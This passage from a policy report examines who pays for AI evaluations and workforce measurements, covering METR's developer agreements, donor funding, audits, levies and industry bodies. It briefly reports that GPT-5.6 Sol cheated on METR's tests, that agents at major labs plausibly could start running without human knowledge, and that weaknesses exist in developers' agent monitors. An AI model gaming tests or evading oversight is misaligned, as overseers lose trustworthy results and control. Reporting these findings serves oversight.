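| US government, through a classified benchmark | How well models can carry out cyberattacks | Officials with access to classified information |
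| EU AI Office | Methods for assessing models, including the risk that people lose control of them | Mainly the regulator |
| Philanthropic donors | Models' abilities and risks; trends in the AI industry | Mostly the public, except where developers redact evidence |
| AI developers | Their own models' abilities, risks and safeguards | The public sees what developers put in system cards |

Public money doesn't guarantee access to the models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. A year later it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still find problems after release, but they are harder for Anthropic to fix by then.

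The American centre has lacked both money and access. Jake Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) recalls that the effort assembled a consortium of more than 200 organisations, but that its own small team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading developers. Taylor thinks this is still true. The $100 million a year in Obernolte and Trahan's bill would help, but the bill is still a draft.

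Developers pay for the most tests and choose what to publish, and their choices match their incentives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports improvements in coding, knowledge work and scientific reasoning, which help sell the models, as well as tests of their risks. Developers report much less about effects outside the product. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 developers' release reports and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact.

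### How far donors can be relied on

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls it the biggest "by far" and says most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient Giving supports.

Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which gave about $47.8 million, or 96 percent, of the $50.1 million in donations since June 2022 for which Epoch AI lists amounts. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's income is lower, because that total leaves out small gifts and paid work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch AI aims to charge those clients at least as much as industry consultants would, and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research.

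Coefficient Giving's awards to Epoch AI have also varied. They fell from $7.1 million in 2023 to $4.1 million in 2024, then rose to $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. Epoch AI's spending probably varied less, since one grant can cover several years. Even so, an organisation that wanted to repeat the same measurement for 20 years could not rely on funding that varies this much. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general-purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. Epoch AI's record is better evidence that this support is unpredictable than that it is insufficient.

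Relying on a few donors also creates a political problem. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that the donors who fund prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then accuse those groups of trying to create business for the evaluators. This makes the evaluators' results easier to dismiss, even though shared funding doesn't show that any of them are wrong. Leicht also thinks evaluators have an incentive to look for frightening new abilities, because these attract the press and make developers' products look powerful. Measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use attracts less attention, though a regulator may need that information more.

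### METR's money and its agreements

METR appears to have a wider range of donors than Epoch AI. It names individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds, the UK AI Security Institute and several foundations, including Pew and Packard. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which provided about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

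METR's funding has grown quickly since then. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is almost five times the 2026 total for those three lines of work, though the commitments may cover several years. For the next year or two, limited access to models and a shortage of qualified staff seem more likely than money to constrain METR's work.

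METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and donations made at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Its rules used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

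Developers give METR free use of their models, which METR describes as significant. This is in-kind support that a developer could withdraw. METR also needs developers' cooperation to test most leading models before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download.

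The terms of its recent partnerships differ in what METR received and in who controlled the published text.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the developer provided | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model and one with fewer safeguards; its raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of access with visible reasoning; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR signed off the final text |
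| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of access, which METR used for tests on five tasks | As for Mythos 5.1 |
| AI research at Anthropic, October | Much more internal information than for the model tests | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could say that it had done so |

METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 was done under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold if it disliked the result, and METR did not need the work to pay its staff. METR had access to the model's reasoning and to information that Anthropic had not published. But it based its conclusions mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement (METR, 2026).

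Anthropic's system card cites METR's result as consistent with the company's own. This agreement provides limited confirmation because METR had only a few tests of its own to catch errors in Anthropic's benchmark scores. If those scores were wrong, both organisations could reach the same mistaken conclusion.

An unpaid evaluator also can't choose how much time it gets or which questions the agreement covers. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) considered whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had followed the thresholds in its policies, so a regulator could not use the report as proof of compliance. Anthropic and METR still used the same unpaid terms for Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn, according to METR's (2026) summary. METR reached its observations on the model on 23 September and published them on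 9 November.

The developer's control over confidential evidence matters more than the lack of a fee. METR (2026) understood that OpenAI would review its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication only to check for secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of that review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

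Anthropic gave METR better terms for a broader study of its internal research, but readers still could not check most of METR's argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they relied on redacted evidence.

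Some evidence suggests that METR deserves that trust. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. Its staff have also disclosed the existence of new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. A timid evaluator would probably not have published such findings. But outsiders can't see what an evaluator left out, or whether a developer that expected bad news declined to take part.

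METR's access is unusually good. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Several of the paper's co-authors, including METR staff, work for organisations that could win business from such audits, but METR's own reports support the paper's description of current practice.

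Better access can't fix a test that no longer works. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. OpenAI had supplied everything METR needed to run the test, but somebody still has to pay for longer tasks that are harder to cheat on, and for people to attempt them.

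### Public money and secret results

Governments sometimes pay for a measurement and then keep it secret. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which the US government would use to define a "covered frontier model", according to Taylor.

Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training on its questions and avoids giving attackers a list of useful techniques. A classified test may work better than a public one for deciding which models the order covers. But insurers, state regulators and hospitals can't use a score they aren't allowed to see, and outside researchers can't check whether the test measures what officials think it does. Taxpayers therefore fund a benchmark with little of the value that justifies subsidising a published figure.

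Taylor wants CAISI to publish a separate set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and tracing the origin of AI-generated material. Taylor answers the objection that publication would help adversaries by saying that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public and that people trust them because of open scrutiny. The comparison holds for methods and results but not for test questions. A good encryption algorithm remains secure after publication because the key stays secret, whereas a published question can become less useful as a test. CAISI could publish how it built a test and how models scored, but keep the questions secret.

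### Which measurements have a steady payer

| Measurement | Who pays now | How secure the funding is |
|---|---|---|
| Human task performance | METR's donors; research grants; developers, for particular tests | Temporary |
| Counts of harmful events | Governments and companies, for reports the law requires; incident databases, for others | Steady for legally required reports; less secure for the rest |
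| Exposure | Driverless car companies, for miles driven | Steady for cars where the law requires it; no regular payer for most other uses |
| Firms' use of AI | Census Bureau | Fairly steady, though the bureau could drop the questions |
| Workers' use of AI | Academics, pollsters and their funders | Temporary |
| Usage records | AI providers | Providers pay to keep records, but nobody pays for regular public statistics from them |

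The large grants of 2026 mostly don't fill these gaps. METR said its $71 million would fund work on autonomous capabilities, monitoring of AI agents, risk assessments and incident investigations, among other projects. Some of the money may pay for human baselines. Incident investigations can explain why something went wrong, but they don't measure exposure. Most of Epoch AI's grants are for general support, so it could spend them on deployment statistics, but it can't make firms answer its questions.

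New laws are creating another source of steady funding for auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. But these audits check whether a company followed its safety plan, which doesn't require anyone to time radiologists, survey workers or publish how many sessions a chatbot ran.

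### A rough size for the gap

The missing human baselines and workforce statistics would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. At the $150 an hour that METR paid software developers, timing skilled people on 30 long tasks would cost about $1.1 million per field, or $5.5 million for five fields. Running two trials a year in each field to compare people working with and without AI would add about $5.4 million, at $535,000 per trial. The Senate's workforce bill would authorise about $10 million a year for its own measures. If adding AI questions to the bill's five surveys cost $1 million per survey, the total would be about $26 million.

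The total could rise quickly if tasks had to lengthen as fast as METR's time horizon has. In the second year, the baselines would then cost between $20 million and $95 million, and the whole programme between $40 million and $115 million. The top of that range is probably too high, because it assumes that AI will advance as fast in every field as it recently has in software. However, surgeons and lawyers charge more than $150 an hour, which would raise the cost.

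This estimate leaves out the testing of AI models, which already receives most of the money. It also leaves out incident rates, because developers would bear most of the cost of counting sessions and searching their logs for harm. Some universities and agencies already pay for parts of the programme, so the gap in the first year is somewhat below $26 million. METR alone raised more than twice that in six months, so donors could afford these measurements if they wanted them.

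AI companies could afford them too. A developer with $50 billion of annual revenue would take in $26 million in less than five hours. This kind of comparison helps in judging whether an industry could afford the measurements, but the right budget depends on how much they would improve decisions. If the developer's revenue doubled, finding out how accurately radiologists read X-rays would cost no more, though the answer might matter to more hospitals.

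A fixed share of revenue could easily produce the wrong amount. One percent of $50 billion is $500 million, about 19 times the first-year estimate, and some of it would probably pay for figures that wouldn't affect any decisions. Esposito and Zhang would instead tie public spending on AI tests to how fast models improve and how much depends on the results. Those are better guides, but a funder couldn't use either to decide what to pay for exposure figures, which a provider can refuse to release at any price.

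## Who should pay: the options compared

Donors, AI companies and governments could each afford the roughly $26 million a year that the missing human baselines and workforce statistics would cost, but some are better suited to pay than others.

The ideal payer would benefit from the measurement or cause the need for it, but be unable to influence the results. It would fund the measurement for as long as it needs repeating, which could be decades for a survey of AI use. It would have the power to compel companies and households to provide data. It would act quickly, because some measurements, such as baselines of people working without AI, may soon be impossible to make.

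No payer meets all five tests. Developers create much of the need for measurement but have the strongest reasons to influence the results. Governments can compel disclosure of data, but they often act more slowly than donors, who have no such power.

Some of these weaknesses matter less if the payer doesn't also choose who does the measuring. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) say there is a case for AI companies paying most of the cost of testing, since they gain most from advanced models, but that a company has a conflict of interest if it also designs the tests or interprets the results. An outside evaluator that depends on repeat business from developers can have a similar conflict.

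### General taxation

Taxes are a good way to fund measurements that inform many unrelated decisions. Labour departments, central banks, colleges and students could all use a figure on how many workers use AI, and it would be impractical to charge each of them for a share. Governments can also make firms answer surveys. Public AI institutes can use classified information when they test models, which Thurnherr and colleagues consider an advantage for subjects such as biological weapons.

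The main objection is that governments may stop paying. The US Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations for federal agencies from 2015 onwards, but it no longer exists, according to Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*

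New questions on AI would probably last longer in an established survey than in a new programme with its own budget. The household survey behind the American unemployment rate, for example, has run since 1940.

Governments can also get measurements from suppliers when they buy AI products. US agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024. Ho and colleagues point out that purchasing rules already let agencies demand prototypes, tests and evidence of quality, and Taylor calls federal purchasing the fastest lever available. Suppliers would pass much of the cost on to taxpayers through higher prices, but Congress would not need to approve a separate measurement budget.

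Before testing a product, buyers need to check that their contract allows it. Ho and colleagues describe a startup that offered a law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of its AI product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. Governments also learn little through purchasing about products they don't buy, such as companion chatbots.

### Reporting duties and audits

A reporting duty makes companies pay to prepare data they already hold. It is the obvious way to get exposure figures, since only the company that runs a chatbot can count its sessions. It needs little public money and continues for as long as the law is in force.

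Reporting costs fall more heavily on small companies. If preparing a report costs $200,000, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $5 million a year, but 0.0004 percent for one earning $50 billion. Exempting every small company would leave gaps, because a small developer's medical chatbot could still hurt people. Regulators could instead ask only a sample of small companies to report each year, as statistical agencies do with small firms.

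Companies might also report false figures, so someone has to check them. Illinois' SB 315 offers one model. Starting in 2028, it requires annual outside audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with very large amounts of computing. Auditors cannot have certain conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The developer must also give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

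If Illinois also required developers to publish session counts, the same auditors could check them at little extra cost.

The main objection to this arrangement is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. The $52 million was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did. An auditor can therefore have a serious conflict of interest even when each client provides only a small share of its income.

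After Enron, Congress set up a board to oversee auditors and restricted the consulting they could do for the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a bigger change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Their experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors, while each plant in the other had to use a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of these auditors' readings, with a 20 percent chance of a check. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

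Where plants hired their own auditors, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

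The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool alone. The random checks may have mattered as much. They were possible because a pollution reading has a right answer that a second person can verify.

A count of chatbot sessions can be checked in a similar way. A regulator could assign an auditor to each developer, pay all the auditors from a common pool, and have someone else recount the sessions for a few randomly chosen days. Repeating an auditor's judgement about a developer's safety plan would be harder. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, opposed SB 315 partly because the bill did not define phrases such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It also said there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for safety audits of frontier models. These are reasonable objections to auditing safety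 judgements, but much weaker objections to auditing counts.

Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for failing to comply. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about half an hour, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine does.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, though developers would still hire the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but it would not stop a developer from looking for the most lenient licensed one.

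### Voluntary funds and industry bodies

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund, a central pool into which each leading developer would pay about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that was $10 million to $50 million per company. Donors could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money.

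An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the evaluators, so developers could not withhold payment from a critical one. The fund would also set minimum qualifications, and an evaluator that worked with only one developer would have to stop evaluating that developer after a fixed period.

Five developers would contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year, which is more than enough for the $26 million programme. Koivula and Tlaie intend the money for testing models, but the fund could pay for human baselines too. However, contributions are voluntary, so each developer could free-ride on the others or leave if it disliked the fund's findings. Fear of losing contributors might make an independent nonprofit as cautious as an evaluator with clients to keep.

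In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful organisation in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new organisation would probably get most of its money from industry, so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to sell a frontier model in the United States.

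The proposal does well on speed. The new body would review its tests about every three months and replace those that had become too easy. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers.

Taylor objects that an industry-funded body would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds.

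FINRA's record gives some support to these worries. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted", FINRA labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, according to Kahn. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it may have an interest in showing that brokers are badly regulated, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labeled no firms at all.

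Careful design could reduce the problem. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, though Nguyen and co-authors warn that public members' interests can change over time. They would also use only non-industry money to fund decisions about what counts as "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. This would keep companies' money away from the decisions where bias would do the most damage.

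The body that developers are setting up has fewer safeguards than FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stockbrokers have to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, but the developers have not said how the new authority would enforce its standards.

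Even a well-run authority would probably leave most of the missing measurements uncollected. Hassabis wants tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but his proposal includes no surveys of workers or trials of people using AI. But the authority would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents. If it got developers to agree on what counts as an incident and a session, their figures would be easier to compare, whoever collected them.

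### A compulsory levy

A government that wants industry money without relying on industry's goodwill can charge a levy. New York and Illinois already do this on a small scale by charging large developers assessments towards the cost of administering their AI laws, according to Cooley. A larger levy could pay for measurement. It would last as long as the law did, and developers could not opt out.

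Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. The fee for an application that required clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year, and fees now fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The money helped the FDA hire more reviewers. New drugs often waited more than two years for a decision before the fees were introduced, but the agency now aims to finish most standard reviews within about a year.

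Drug companies that pay these fees aren't clients in the way that Enron was, because they can't take an application to a more lenient American agency if they dislike the FDA's decision. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate targets for how quickly the agency must work. Daniel Carpenter and co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. A levy for AI measurement would be safer if the companies paying it had no part in setting the programme's targets.

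At first, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI levy that paid only for tests before release would leave no money for measuring incident rates. Congress also lets the FDA collect the fees only if it keeps up its own spending on drug reviews, so the fees can't just replace tax money. AI measurement would need the same protection, or a legislature might use the levy as an excuse to cut funding for its statistical agencies.

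Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year from customers in one country and the government charges them a levy of 0.05 percent of that revenue. The levy would raise $50 million a year, enough to cover the first year's $26 million and leave $24 million for checking session counts and incident reports, which the estimate omits. In the second year, longer human baselines could increase the cost to between $40 million and $115 million. The same levy would cover the lower figure but less than half of the higher one.

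The next table shows the rate that would exactly cover each cost.

| Cost of the programme | Rate if revenue is $50 billion | Rate if revenue is $100 billion | Rate if revenue is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 million (first year) | 0.052% | 0.026% | 0.013% |
| $40 million (second year, low) | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| $115 million (second year, high) | 0.23% | 0.115% | 0.058% |

A government should set the budget first and then calculate the levy rate, since a fixed share of revenue could raise far too much or too little. A legal maximum of, say, 0.1 percent of revenue would reassure companies that the levy would stay small.

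Developers would probably pass some of the levy on to customers. If they passed on all of it, a rate of 0.05 percent would add 12 cents a year to a $20 monthly subscription. People who never use AI would pay nothing, even though they might benefit from better unemployment statistics. This arrangement is reasonable when AI creates the need for a measurement, but harder to justify when the levy funds the ordinary work of statistical agencies.

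Small developers need protection from a sudden charge. If the levy applied to all of a company's revenue once it passed $500 million, the threshold in Illinois, a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe about $250,000. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the same company would owe $500. Exempting the first $500 million would cost the government at most $250,000 per company.

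The levy is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may earn little from them directly, while cloud companies earn money by running them for customers. The levy could therefore apply to any company that sells access to a model, even if it didn't build the model. A cloud company earning $2 billion from selling access would owe $750,000 after the exemption. A bank that ran a free model on its own computers would pay nothing, and only a survey would reveal that it was using AI.

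Koivula and Tlaie's alternative, a charge on capital spending, would reach developers that give their models away. But companies often build data centres in one country to serve customers in another, so a country with many AI users and few data centres would collect very little. Revenue is the better base for a national levy, although companies that sell AI as part of a larger product could dispute how much of the price to count. At such low rates they would gain little by cheating, since a company that hid $1 billion of revenue would save $500,000.

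The most serious difficulty with the levy is political. AI companies would have a strong reason to oppose it, and the people who would benefit might hardly notice it. Some developers already support paying for an industry body, so a levy that replaced those contributions might meet less resistance than one charged on top of them.

### Donors, insurers and an independent centre

Donors can act faster than legislatures. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, while a bill for better workforce statistics took more than seven months to reach a subcommittee hearing. Most donors also have no product whose test scores they want to protect. But they can't make anyone hand over data, and they may lose interest.

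Short-term donor funding is less of a problem for work that needs to be done only once. Ho and colleagues suggest an AI Evaluation Fund that would spend all its money over a limited period and then close. Such a fund would suit baselines of people working without AI, because researchers could use the results for years. A fixed closing date would also make it harder for governments to delay paying in the hope that donors would continue.

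Ho and colleagues also want an organisation for AI modelled on MDRC, a nonprofit that runs randomised trials of social programmes. The Ford Foundation and several federal agencies provided much of MDRC's early support in the 1970s, and it still exists half a century later. MDRC shows that joint funding can create a lasting research organisation, but one example doesn't show how often this works.

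In *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul*, Julia Lane, an economist who helped create a major Census Bureau programme on jobs and workers, proposes using joint funding for a broader project, a Center for Data and Evidence outside the federal government. It would begin by using online job advertisements and CVs to study AI's effect on jobs, and would develop common formats for combining data from different sources. The government could later adopt the methods that worked.

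Lane argues that federal agencies can't hire people, upgrade their computers or get approvals quickly enough to keep up with AI. She also doubts that an administrator filling in a 52-page form knows how AI has affected a large firm's workers. The first criticism is stronger than the second, because executives and administrative staff give fairly similar answers about whether a firm uses AI. However, Lane's example is the effect on workers' skills, which is much harder for anyone to report.

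Like donors, the centre couldn't compel anyone to answer. Job advertisements show what employers say they want, but not whom they hire, and many jobs never appear online. The centre would therefore be more useful for developing new methods than for replacing official surveys. Lane expects building it to cost much less than continuing to rely on the present system, but gives no budget.

Insurers have a more direct interest in incident rates, because they need them to set prices. American car insurers have long paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes the results. By 2012 most new cars did well in its older frontal test, so it introduced a harder one in which only the car's front corner hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers then changed their designs. The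 insurers had paid to replace a test that had become too easy, and many AI benchmarks need replacing for the same reason.

Car insurers benefit from safer cars whoever makes them, and in nearly every state drivers must buy insurance. These insurers also have millions of past claims that show which crashes are expensive. AI insurers have far fewer claims, and one faulty model could harm many of their customers at once. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could reward independent testing with lower premiums, but only if laws were clearer about who is liable for harm. Until then, an insurer that is unsure of the risk can refuse to cover AI, which costs less than measuring the risk.

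### Which payer for which measurement

The right combination differs between measurements, mainly because some need legal powers and others don't.

| Measurement | Who should pay | Who should do the work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baselines | Donors at first, then a levy | Universities and nonprofit evaluators | Donors can act while people still work without AI; later models create the need for longer tasks |
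| Trials of people working with AI | A levy; large buyers, for products they may adopt | Researchers whom the developer does not choose | New models make old trials out of date; buyers benefit directly from the results |
| Surveys of firms and workers | Taxpayers | Statistical agencies | The benefits are widely spread, and agencies can make firms answer and keep the survey going |
| Usage records | AI providers, for preparing the data; taxpayers, for turning them into statistics | Statistical agencies | Providers already hold the records; agencies can match them to other data in confidence |
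| Incident reports and exposure | Companies, for reporting and counting; a levy, for checks | Companies, with auditors whom a regulator assigns | Only companies can count most sessions, and they have a reason to undercount harm |

The case for taxpayers funding surveys is the strongest in the table, partly because AI companies have little influence over how a household answers. The case for funding trials through a levy on developers is less certain, because employers also benefit from trials and create some of the need for them. But charging thousands of employers would cost more to administer than charging a few developers, and employers would pay part of the developer levy anyway through higher prices.

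Without a levy, a voluntary fund like Koivula and Tlaie's could pay for baselines and trials, provided developers had no say in choosing the researchers. If one developer refused to contribute, the others could still pay for a useful trial. Collecting usage records and exposure figures requires a legal duty to report as well as money.

### When other countries benefit too

A country that publishes a good human baseline pays the whole cost, but every other country can use the result, so countries can free-ride on each other just as companies do. The problem is worst for baselines and trials, since a study of how quickly American programmers work would also be useful in Canada. It is much smaller for surveys of AI use, because Canada would still have to survey its own firms.

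Countries might be more willing to contribute if they shared the work. At the costs estimated earlier, baselines and trials in five fields would cost about $10.9 million a year. Five countries could each take one field, pay about $2.2 million a year, and get the results for all five. They would need to agree on the same instructions and scoring, and to trust each other's work. In such a small group, everyone would notice if one country failed to publish, which would put useful pressure on each of them. Some studies would also need to be repeated locally, because radiologists in different countries have different training and equipment.

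Governments have shown more interest in cooperating on dangerous models. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could also publish common definitions of incidents and sessions, which would cost much less than testing models.

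One country's regulator could set standards for others without any treaty. Kahn notes that many countries rely heavily on the FDA's decisions about drugs, and thinks a strict American AI body might gain similar influence. But Nguyen and co-authors expect American allies to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body funded by AI companies. Letting those countries help choose the tests, or run some themselves, would probably do more to win their trust than asking them to accept the results.

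Other countries also need data about their own citizens' use of AI, much of which American companies hold. They could make reporting a condition of selling AI services to their residents. Common formats would save companies from preparing a different report for each country. Levies need similar coordination. If ten countries each charged a developer 0.05 percent of its worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 0.5 percent in total. Charging only for sales to each country's own residents would keep the total from exceeding 0.05 percent.
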